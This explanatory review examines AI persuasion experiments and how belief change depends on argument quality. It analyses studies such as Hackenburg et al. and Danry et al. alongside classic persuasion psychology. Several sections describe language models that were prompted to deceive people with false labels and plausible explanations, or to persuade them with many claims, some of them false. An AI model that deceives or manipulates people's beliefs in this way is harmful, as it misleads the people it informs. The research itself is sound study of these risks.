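# Belief change as a function of argument quality in AI persuasion experiments

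## What the quality slope measures

AI persuasion experiments test how much text from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants rate their agreement with a statement, interact with a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. The difference between the two ratings is the *belief change*, which is positive when participants move toward the conclusion the model argued for. Researchers then typically average the belief change and subtract the control group's average to get *total persuasion*, which measures how far people moved regardless of argument quality.

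A smaller group of experiments tests whether good arguments change people's beliefs more than bad ones. *Argument quality* means how well an argument supports its conclusion, judged by a stated standard that does not depend on how many people the argument persuades. The *quality slope* is the extra belief change that a one-step increase in quality produces. If a chatbot can shift public opinion ten points with a sound argument but not at all with an unsound one, people are using the reasons it gives them. If it can shift opinion ten points with either argument, people are not using those reasons, though total persuasion might be the same in both cases.

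### What total persuasion leaves out

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled twelve effect sizes from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared messages from language models with messages from people. They used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% interval from -0.048 to 0.093, so the models and the humans came out about level. (Their search ended in May 2025 and the newest model in the set was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimate concerns systems that are now old.)

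The researchers coded each study for model, topic area, format, length, personalization, source of participants and outcome, but not for argument quality. Two of the twelve effects measure how persuasive readers judged a message to be, not belief change. Results also varied across studies by much more than chance would predict, and the researchers attributed about 76% of the variation to real differences between studies. Differences in argument quality could explain part of that, but nobody can tell from the variables they coded.

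In a far larger comparison with newer models, AI clearly out-persuaded people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated one of ten UK policy stances on a 0–100 scale, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved people 8.3 points more than a control chat about a non-political topic, and the AI moved them a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control, and the AI moved them a further 5.9. In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to donate real money from a £1 bonus.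 The AI raised giving by 21.3% of the bonus, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%.

These are all totals. Every AI persuader in the three attitude experiments used the same basic strategy of supplying information, and no experiment randomly assigned some participants to a worse-reasoned version of the same case. The closest was a condition that limited the AI to human speed and message length. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Message length and pace changed along with the number of claims, and the count includes false claims, so these drops don't isolate the effect of argument quality, even if more claims make a better argument.

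Across thirteen human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each extra claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration a particular person cares about, or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations require participants to respond to the content of the claims, while the third could hold even if they hardly read them. The data do not distinguish between the explanations, since all three would produce the same total persuasive effect.

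The team also argues indirectly that people did some real thinking. Attitude change that rests on shallow evaluation tends to fade faster, so if the AI had just overwhelmed people with long, rapid messages, its effect should have faded faster than the humans'. When the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. This is some evidence against pure inattention, but only weak evidence that people weighed reasons, because both effects had mostly gone and the human one was no longer distinguishable from zero.

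Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, object that earlier designs risk "treating all persuasion as equal". They distinguish deferring to an adviser, which means believing something because the adviser said it, from judging the adviser's reasons for oneself. Both change beliefs, and they can happen together. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the reasons and measure whether the belief change varies with them.

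### The regression and its interaction term

Suppose each participant sees one argument, and each argument has a quality score. The simplest model of the result is:

belief change = a + b × quality + error

Here *a* is the belief change that an argument of quality zero produces, *b* is the quality slope, and the error term covers everything else that makes one person's belief change more than another's. With only two kinds of argument, weak (0) and strong (1), *b* is the average belief change after strong arguments minus the average after weak ones. Experimenters need to assign the arguments at random, because otherwise *b* will also reflect any other differences between the conversations with strong arguments and those with weak ones.

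Average belief change alone cannot show how much people respond to argument quality. Averaging the equation over everybody gives average belief change = a + b × average quality, which is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose people move 10 points on average and half the arguments are strong (made-up numbers). Then a = 10 with b = 0 fits, which would mean people move for any argument, but so does a = 0 with b = 20, which would mean they move only for strong ones.

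Comparing two interfaces takes one more step. An interface can be any way of presenting the AI to people, such as a chat window, a static message, or an answer with or without supporting arguments. With interface A scored 0 and interface B scored 1, the model becomes:

belief change = a + b × quality + c × interface + d × (quality × interface) + error

The slope is *b* under A and *b + d* under B, so the interaction term *d* is the difference between the two slopes. The term *c* is the gap between the interfaces when the arguments are weak.

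Here is an invented example, in points of belief change relative to a control group, with equal numbers of people seeing strong and weak arguments:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Total persuasion | Quality slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 12 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Interface B | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 7 |

The coefficients are a = 10, b = 2, c = -9 and d = 5. Interface A produces more than twice as much total persuasion as B, but its effect depends less on argument quality. Under A, a weak argument shifts belief by 10 points and a strong one by 12. Under B, the shifts are 1 and 8. An experimenter who tested only strong arguments would see 12 against 8 and could not tell that the slopes differed.

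With four equal groups and the same spread in each, the standard error of the interaction term *d* is twice the standard error of the difference in total persuasion between the interfaces, so estimating *d* with equal precision takes four times as many participants. An experiment can therefore be large enough to rank two interfaces by total persuasion but much too small to compare their slopes.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an actual comparison roughly like this one. Participants chose between two possible answers after seeing a language model's guess, and some also saw model-written arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments moved less toward the guess, by an average of 1.07 log-odds, compared with 1.60 for those who didn't. Starting from 50%, these shifts would lead to about 74% and 83%. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate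 when the guess was wrong.

A group that moves less toward every guess will do better on the wrong ones without being any better at spotting them, so doing better on wrong guesses is not enough to show a steeper slope, even if quality is defined as whether the guess is right. The interaction term measures whether the gap between movement toward right guesses and movement toward wrong guesses was larger with the arguments on screen. Overall accuracy was 73% with arguments and 69% without, which suggests a larger gap, though the confidence intervals overlap.

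Landes and colleagues apply the same idea in a slightly different form. They model each person's ratings before and after the advice and include a justification × time interaction, which captures how much the change depends on the reasons in the advice. Their AI adviser recommended the selfish option in everyday dilemmas and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. People moved about 7 points toward the advice when it came with no reasons and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were absurd. Good reasons had no statistically significant advantage over none. A single *b* would fit a straight line through these three conditions and describe neither step properly. A quality slope therefore applies only to the step between two specified kinds of argument, and it can be steep at the bottom of the scale and close to zero further up.

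### Yardsticks of argument quality

The quality slope depends on how argument quality is judged. The experiments use several standards: validity, the truth of the premises, the amount and relevance of the evidence, the truth of the conclusion, and ratings by experts or readers.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) applied this test to short AI explanations of why a news headline or trivia statement was true or false. Each author separately broke the explanations into premises, inferences and conclusions and checked whether the conclusion followed. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organization, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI explained that this was true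 because the organization had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. The headline does not follow from that premise, even if the tour was real.

Danry and colleagues coded the truth of the premises separately, using standard fact-checking methods. The separation matters because a premise can be true but irrelevant to the conclusion, or false but still entail it. Strict validity is a demanding standard for ordinary reasoning, where good evidence usually makes a conclusion likely but not certain. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) collects definitions that include a less strict standard, cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are rationally worthy of belief, relevant to the conclusion, and together strong enough to make it rational to draw that conclusion.

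Other researchers vary the *amount and relevance of the evidence*. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. They compared a baseline in which the AI used evidence, counterargument and reasoning with a condition in which they told it to persuade without any of these. Counting checkable claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, is an easier way to measure the amount of evidence, but every claim counts equally, whether it is decisive, irrelevant or made up.

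The *truth of the conclusion* is the easiest measure of argument quality to apply. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 questions with objectively correct answers, on subjects such as physics and probability, and had advisers argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. This measures the argument only indirectly. In one of their conversations, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade someone of the correct answer, which counts as a good argument by this measure.

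The quality slope also depends on a correct answer key. One of Danry and colleagues' trivia examples is "The black box in a plane is black". They label this statement true and the explanation that the box is bright orange deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so the labels in this example look reversed. If the same error went into the data, participants who learned the truth from that item would count as deceived.

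Researchers can also measure argument quality by having people rate the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other areas. Expert raters scored, among other things, how central each critique's target was to the position, how successfully the critique attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. Ratings by ordinary readers are easier to collect but can be circular, since a reader may call an argument strong only because it persuaded her.

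These yardsticks can disagree badly about the same argument. Here is one from the dataset, lightly reworded:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is almost certainly false, because nobody's beliefs are all true. The argument offers no evidence about Bertie or Madeline, and there is no answer key for its conclusion. In the dataset, it is meant to show that one can derive an "ought" from premises that only describe what "is", and the experts thought it failed. They gave overall scores of 0.95 to 1.00 to a critique that pointed out that "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" already commits us to a claim about what people ought to do, and 0 to 0.05 to one that located the hidden "ought" in the statement about what she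 believes. Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, gave the second critique 0.9.

An experimenter would class the Aunt Dahlia argument as strong when sorting by validity but weak when sorting by evidence. With enough arguments like this, the same participants could show a positive quality slope in one analysis and a negative one in the other.

On moral and philosophical questions, the truth of the conclusion can't be used to judge an argument's quality, because there is no agreed answer to check against. Validity can still be checked, but it excludes too little, as the Aunt Dahlia example shows. Fact-checking and counting evidence can assess the factual premises but not the moral ones, which are often the ones in dispute. Relevance is a better measure, at least at the extremes. One of the absurd reasons in the experiment by Landes and colleagues was that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated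 if they sell too cheaply, and no moral theory is needed to see that this is a bad reason.

Expert ratings are the most general option left. Cooper and colleagues argue that philosophical arguments are easier to judge than philosophical conclusions, especially in the context of the surrounding debate. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but opposing camps often agree on which arguments are important. For example, philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare) is correct. But people on both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is nearly irrelevant if someone defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

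The ratings are still partly subjective, and they come from very few people. Cooper rated almost every critique, while the next most active rater did 211. For one critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, four raters scored its strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The authors say it is often ambiguous whether a weakness belongs under strength or centrality, and they recommend using the product of the two. Overall scores are probably the safer basis for the quality scale in a persuasion experiment on a moral question. The strong and weak arguments should also score far enough apart that disagreements of this size would not reverse their order.

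## How persuasion research has built strong and weak arguments

Psychologists measured quality slopes long before language models could write arguments. The standard method comes from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who gave students strong or weak messages in favor of the same proposal and varied how much the proposal mattered to the students. The proposal was usually that universities should require final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Many later researchers reused these messages, so much of what psychologists know about argument quality comes from arguments for this one exam.

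### The elaboration likelihood model

The method is based on the *elaboration likelihood model*. Elaboration means thinking about the arguments in a message that bear on the issue. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, people who are both motivated and able to think hard take the "central route" and judge the arguments on their merits. People who lack either take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. Attitudes formed by the central route should also last longer, which Hackenburg and colleagues assume when they argue from the durability of the AI's effect.

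The model predicts an interaction like the one in the comparison of two interfaces, but between argument quality and the amount of thinking. The quality slope should be steeper when people think harder. More thinking should make a strong message more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive, rather than making people harder to persuade in general. Simply Psychology describes experiments on distraction that fit this prediction. Distracting people usually made strong messages less persuasive, but moderate distraction could make weak messages more persuasive because it interrupted the objections people would otherwise have thought of.

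### The 1981 experiment

The classic test is *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981). The researchers told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was considering policy changes, and asked them to rate a recorded policy statement for broadcast quality. Each student listened on headphones to the same speaker arguing for a new exam. Half the students believed the changes would come the following year, and half believed they would come in ten years, when the exam could no longer affect them. The researchers also told half the students that the statement was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and the other half that a local high school class had written the report.

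The strong and weak versions were equally long, and each contained eight arguments. The strong one used statistics and other data, such as evidence that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak one relied more on quotations, opinions and examples. In one of these, a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic position. The equal numbers were deliberate. Shelly Chaiken had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments, but a listener who did no thinking at all could still notice that six is more than two. (Hackenburg and colleagues' counts of claims are ambiguous in the same way.)

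Here are the students' average attitudes toward the exam afterward, in standardized scores. A separate group that heard no message scored -0.18.

| When the exam would start | Supposed source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Quality slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | -0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | -0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
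| In ten years | High school class | -0.12 | -0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the quality slope was about 1.1 when the exam was close enough that the students might have to sit it, and about 0.3 when it was too far away to affect them. The Carnegie Commission's advantage over the high school class was larger when the exam was far away (about 0.7) than when it was close (about 0.1). Both interactions were statistically significant.

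This is good evidence that the slope got steeper, but it doesn't show that the slope was flat at first. The 95% interval for the slope in the ten-year condition, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from roughly -0.1 to 0.8, so students with nothing at stake may have ignored argument quality or been fairly sensitive to it.

The students also rated the author as more qualified after strong arguments (7.6 on an 11-point scale) than after weak ones (4.9). The supposed source made a smaller difference to these ratings, which were 6.8 for the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 for the high school class. Some of the effect of argument quality could therefore have come through the students' opinion of the author. That probably does not explain why argument quality had such a large effect in the next-year condition, though, since the supposed source made little difference there.

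Better memory does not explain the result either. Students recalled more of the strong arguments than the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2), but those with more at stake recalled no more than the others, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. Petty and colleagues conclude that persuasion depends on how people evaluate the arguments. In two of the weak-argument groups, attitudes were noticeably less favorable than among students who had heard no arguments, so the weak arguments may have backfired. However, these differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers surveyed the 18 comparison students about two years after the main experiment.

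Later reviews mostly support the interaction. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects "broadly confirmed the model's central prediction", according to Simply Psychology. An older meta-analysis, Stiff's *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* (1985), found that supporting information had more effect on attitudes the more involved people were. But the effect of the source's credibility rose with involvement and then fell, which does not fit a simple choice between two routes. Stiff asked why someone who cares about an issue should not look at both the arguments and the person making them. He also expected people who knew more about a topic to respond more to supporting information, but found that they did not.

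Ellen Langer's 1978 photocopier experiment is an early example of a similar pattern in behavior. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier, and gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favor was small, 60% agreed with no reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When it was large, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Agreement was therefore one percentage point higher with the real reason than with the empty one for a small favor, and 18 points higher for a large one. But each large-favor group had only about 25 people, so the 18-point gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that an empty reason can work for a small favor than that people start to weigh reasons when the favor is large.

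### The circularity objection

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by first testing a pool of candidates on other people. They took the strong arguments from those that produced mostly favorable thoughts, and the weak ones from those that produced mostly counterarguments. Petty and Cacioppo defined strong and weak messages the same way.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) sets out an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe that the main result follows from the definition of a strong argument. If strong arguments are the ones that people like when they think about them, then it is true by definition that they persuade people who think about them. If an experiment found no difference between strong and weak arguments among people who were thinking hard, researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong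 arguments or had failed to make people think, not that the model was wrong.

A reasonable reply is that the pretest makes it likely that careful thinkers will prefer the strong message, but it does not show how people respond when they are not thinking carefully, or guarantee that a starting date of next year will make anybody think harder. The students in the 1981 experiment could have responded to argument quality equally in both conditions, which would have counted against the model. The definition therefore makes the steep slope unsurprising, but it does not account for the difference between the slopes.

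The reply works if the aim is to study thinking. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, writes that researchers have generally treated argument quality as an "expedient methodological tool" rather than a meaningful concept in itself. They used pairs of messages to detect how much people were thinking. But they seldom measured the thinking separately. Simply Psychology notes that they often inferred it from the effect of argument quality, which the thinking was supposed to explain.

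The reply is not enough if the question is whether people follow good reasons, because a fallacy that most readers liked would pass the pretest as a strong argument.

### Judging the original arguments by independent standards

The 2002 study judged Petty and Cacioppo's own material, nine strong and nine weaker arguments for the exam, without relying on readers' reactions. Two judges broke each argument down into its parts and asked a fixed set of critical questions about each part. One of the strong arguments, for example, reports that average grades at Duke University rose by 31% after the exam came in, compared with 8% at similar universities without it, because students worked harder and professors taught better. The judges asked whether there was reason to doubt the rise and whether something else could explain it. (Something else could. Perhaps students had stopped spending time on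 irrelevant subjects.)

The strong arguments got a favorable answer to 90% of the questions and an unfavorable one to 3%, while the weaker arguments got 71% and 25%. So the pretest had picked out arguments that were also better by an independent standard, which greatly weakens the circularity objection for this set of messages, though not for others. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* examines the weak arguments in a range of studies and reports that researchers often use no independent criteria. Some of these weak arguments promised less attractive consequences than the strong ones, and others promised consequences that were irrelevant to the participants.

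An argument for a policy can be weak in two ways: the policy may be unlikely to have the promised effect, or the effect may not be worth having. One of the weak arguments for the exam was that it would make students more anxious. Even conclusive evidence of that would give most students no reason to want the exam. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) argued that the classic messages mix the two kinds of weakness. When they had people rate the messages, the strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable the effects were, but not in how likely they seemed. The two judges in the 2002 study saw differences in both, so ordinary readers had apparently missed the weaknesses in evidence.

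The 2002 researchers then tested this directly. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read about a proposed oral final exam, due either at their own university the next year or at Leiden in about ten years. The promised benefits were the same in every version, and only the evidence got worse:

- In both versions, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
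- The claim that the exam improved teaching came from the Ministry of Education in the strong version, but from a teacher in the weak one.
- The strong version supported the claim about higher starting salaries with examples from two universities, and the weak version with a single example from a hotel and catering school.

Argument quality had no detectable effect on attitudes, whether or not the exam would affect the students. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of half a standard deviation, so it does not show that quality has no effect. The thoughts that the students wrote down are more informative, because only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the weaknesses, even though the researchers had adjusted the texts in pilot tests to make sure that people could see them.

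The researchers suggest that the steep slopes in the classic experiments came from how desirable the promised effects were, not from the evidence for them. They also acknowledge that their students may have lacked the motivation or ability to spot the flaws. O'Keefe had complained about exactly this excuse, though it could still be true.

If the suggestion is right, the classic results are limited as evidence about AI persuasion. A bigger benefit is a better reason to adopt a policy, so people who respond to it are responding to argument quality. But to decide whether a headline is true or a conspiracy happened, people have to judge the evidence, because the attractiveness of a conclusion is no reason to believe it. The 1981 slope of 1.1 may be a poor guide to how well they do that.

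### Does normatively good argument persuade?

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), O'Keefe started from things a responsible arguer ought to do, such as stating the conclusion and answering objections, and collected the results of meta-analyses on whether doing them makes a message more persuasive.

| Feature of the message | Number of studies | Average effect (correlation) |
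|---|---|---|
| States its conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
| States its conclusion more specifically | 18 | 0.10 |
| Names the sources of its information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spells out its supporting arguments more completely | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refutes opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | -0.05 |

Good conduct in argument made messages slightly more persuasive. A correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a difference of a little under 0.3 standard deviations, about a quarter of the slope that Petty and colleagues found among students with something at stake. Most of these features also concern how openly people argue rather than how good their reasons are, so a bad argument can still state its conclusion clearly and name its sources. The experiments on naming sources mostly used good ones, and O'Keefe says the few that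 used poor ones gave inconsistent results. Adding sources, premises and refutations also usually makes a message longer, and the extra length could persuade people by itself.

### Readers' ratings depend on what they already believe

Participants' ratings of an argument's strength partly measure whether they already agree with its conclusion, so asking for ratings may not avoid these problems. Petty and colleagues used such ratings as a manipulation check, and the students gave the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5.

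Survey experiments with GPT-3, an early large language model, show how much ratings of argument strength can depend on the rater's own position. Participants described a political issue they considered important, and GPT-3 wrote four arguments for their position and four against it. Participants rated the strength of all eight on a 7-point scale, and scored the arguments for their own side 2.7 points higher on average. On an issue they cared less about, the gap was about half a point. Their ratings of factual accuracy followed the same pattern.

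GPT-3's arguments against people's favorite positions were probably no worse than its arguments for them. In another test, 200 other people compared GPT-3's arguments with human ones from Kialo, a debating website. They preferred GPT-3's opposing arguments half the time and its supporting arguments only 40% of the time.

If experimenters measured quality with ratings like these, an argument would count as strong for its supporters and weak for its opponents. Supporters may have little room to move and opponents may refuse to, so the estimated slope of belief change against quality could be too shallow or too steep, depending on the sample. People's starting positions can matter even when researchers fix the strong and weak versions in advance. Schreiner, Appel and colleagues found that stories with strong arguments changed attitudes more than stories with weak ones, but that the size of the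 advantage depended on what readers thought beforehand.

### Messages that mix strong and weak arguments

In the classic design, each person gets a message whose arguments are all strong or all weak. Real persuaders mix the two, and so do language models that make dozens of claims in a conversation. If people add up the strength of the arguments, a weak one should help a little or at worst do nothing, but if they average it, adding a weak argument to strong ones makes the message less persuasive.

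In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) compared a single strong argument with the same argument preceded by three or four weaker ones. The table gives average attitudes toward each project and ratings of how strong the weaker arguments were, both on 5-point scales. Participants themselves rated the weaker arguments for the first two projects, and students in a pretest rated those for the others.

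| Project | Rated strength of the lesser arguments | Strong argument alone | Strong and lesser arguments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 3.2 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Rerouting a railway line | 2.8 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 2.3 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Annual health check, moderate arguments | 3.4 | 3.56 | 4.07 |
| Annual health check, weak arguments | 1.6 | 3.56 | 3.11 |

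Extra arguments made a message more persuasive when people rated them above the middle of the scale and less persuasive when they rated them below it. The health check study is the clearest example, because Obermaier and Koch predicted both results. Its strong argument was that the check can catch heart disease early. People became keener on the check when the message added that patients could get dietary advice and that the checks would save the health system money. They became less keen when it added instead that patients would get a free video about cholesterol and a break from their daily routine.

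If people simply averaged the arguments, the moderate ones should have hurt too, since people rated them well below the strong one. Simple adding doesn't fit the results either, because weak arguments that each counted for something should not have hurt. Averaging could still explain the results if the average includes the reader's initial opinion, since a moderate argument could then make a lukewarm reader more favorable. Or people might add but count a weak argument against the project, perhaps because they infer that its supporters have nothing better to offer. None of the four experiments had a group that read no arguments, so they cannot show whether weak arguments on their own leave people less favorable than they were before.

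Obermaier and Koch chose unfamiliar local projects that participants had little reason to care about. Under the elaboration likelihood model, argument quality should therefore have had little effect. But people who read only the strong argument for the railway (it would save half an hour) were more favorable to it, by over one standard deviation, than people who read only the three weak ones (such as a route with fewer curves).

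The difficulty of the judgment may explain the discrepancy. Simply Psychology describes a rival to the elaboration likelihood model, the "unimodel" of Kruglanski and Thompson, in which people process arguments and cues in the same way and differ only in how much effort they can spend. Seeing that half an hour matters more than a few curves takes almost no effort. Working out that new tutorials could explain a rise in grades takes more effort, and the Nijmegen students seem not to have managed it even for their own exam.

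Mixed messages also make it harder to define a one-step increase in quality. Adding three weak arguments to a strong one might slightly increase the total support for the conclusion, but it lowers the average quality. In the health-check experiment, this made people less favorable, so the slope is negative if quality means total support and positive if it means the average. With the moderate arguments, both signs are reversed.

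## Experiments with logically flawed AI arguments

The Nijmegen students overlooked almost every weakness in the evidence for their new exam. An explanation can also fail more plainly, by giving a reason that doesn't support its conclusion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI persuades people less when its explanations have this flaw. The paper reports the final version of the experiment that supplied the "Abort-a-Palooza" example. Langer's finding that an empty reason can work as well as a real one partly motivated the experiment.

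### The headline experiment

Each of the 589 American participants judged 20 news headlines. They rated each one on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see a label with an explanation ("This is true because...") and 289 to see only the label. The label-only group is a *bare-assertion arm*, meaning the AI states its conclusion without giving reasons. In both groups, about half the labels were wrong. Danry and colleagues call the wrong feedback deceptive and the correct feedback honest.

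GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", five times each for 40 headlines. The researchers ranked the results, favoring those that were close in meaning to the headline and not repetitive. They checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked explanations, then dropped some at random until they had similar numbers of valid and invalid ones. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Exactly half of the 56 explanations are invalid in the full list, which Danry and colleagues published with their 2024 preprint.

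One valid argument concerns the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland". The AI said this was false because Biden had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might go there later. The premise is untrue, but if it were true, the headline would have to be false. An invalid argument concerns the false headline "Fauci Awarded Nobel Peace Prize". The AI said this was true because Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official, had received an honor for his research on HIV and for fostering international collaboration. He could have received such an honor without winning a Nobel Prize.

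### What an explanation adds to a label

Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points beyond the effect of a bare wrong label, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72. However, both numbers are interaction terms, not differences between the people who saw explanations and those who didn't. Adding up the regression coefficients gives the average ratings after feedback:

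| Headline | Correct label | Correct label with explanation | Wrong label | Wrong label with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong label increased the label's effect on belief by about a quarter of a point, whether the label called a false headline true or a true headline false. The figure of 0.32 also includes the 0.07 points by which honest explanations lowered belief in false headlines. The figure of -0.72 measures how much the effect of explanations differed between true and false headlines.

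A quarter of a point is small on this scale, but not compared with the effect of the label alone. People seem to have started at about 2.0 on the false headlines, judging by their final ratings and how much those ratings had changed. A wrong label alone therefore moved them about 0.4 points, and a wrong label with an explanation moved them about 0.65.

The paper's title is based on a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. This comparison varies the truth of the conclusion, not the logic of the argument, and honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who starts at 2.0 on a false headline can move only one point toward "Definitely False" but three points toward "Definitely True". The researchers suggest that deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional,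 but the scale would favor them even if they were not.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, the team had reached a slightly different conclusion, that people were just as likely to believe deceptive explanations as honest ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, showed 128 people explanations for 14 headlines. On false headlines, accuracy rose from 63% to 79% after honest explanations and fell to 26% after deceptive ones. On true headlines, it rose from 53% to 84% and fell to 42%. The researchers based their conclusion on the significant drop in accuracy after deceptive explanations. That drop shows that deceptive explanations worked, but not that they worked as well as honest ones, and the changes in accuracy were quite unequal. The experiment did not compare valid explanations with invalid ones.

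### Valid against invalid explanations

The important comparison for how belief changes with argument quality is between valid and invalid deceptive explanations in the 2025 paper by Danry and colleagues. They report that invalid explanations led to lower belief in false headlines than valid ones did (a coefficient of -0.35, p = 0.02), and suggest that some participants noticed that the reason did not connect to the label. For true headlines, they report a coefficient of -0.31 (p = 0.13) and conclude that validity had no significant effect.

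The coefficient for true headlines would be odd if it meant what it appears to mean. A deceptive explanation of a true headline argues that the headline is false, so a lower rating means that the explanation persuaded people more. A coefficient of -0.31 would suggest that bad logic worked better than good logic. But the regression table in the appendix has +0.31, and this is once again an interaction term. The differences in rating between invalid and valid deceptive explanations are sums of several coefficients:

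- False headlines: 0.12 - 0.35 = -0.23
- True headlines: 0.12 - 0.10 - 0.35 + 0.31 = -0.02

The quality slope is therefore about 0.23 points on false headlines and about zero on true ones if validity is coded 0 or 1, as a note under the table describes. But the methods section describes validity as standardized, which would put valid and invalid explanations two units apart and make the differences -0.46 on false headlines and -0.04 on true ones. The standardized version is probably right, because it fits the averages elsewhere in the paper better.

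A more serious problem is that this regression appears to include people who saw no explanations. The researchers write that they used only ratings from people who saw explanations, and those people gave 6,000 final ratings. But the table lists 11,780 observations, which is 20 for each of the 589 participants. The averages also suggest that everyone was included. For true headlines with deceptive feedback, the regression implies ratings of about 2.5 whether or not the explanation was valid, which matches the average for all participants (2.48) but not for those who saw explanations (2.36).

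So the estimate seems to include 289 people who saw none of the explanations that made items "valid" or "invalid". Any difference in their ratings between the two kinds of item must have come from the headlines themselves. The data and code are public in MIT Media Lab's *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, so somebody could rerun the analysis on the explanation group alone.

Rerunning it would not remove the influence of the headlines, though. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. Four false headlines had valid explanations, including one about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and then delete it. Seven had invalid ones, including "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", about a former vice president and the prison at Guantanamo Bay. People may have found the Cheney story harder to believe whatever the AI told them. The regression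 also used final ratings instead of belief change, so any initial difference in how believable the headlines were would affect the result.

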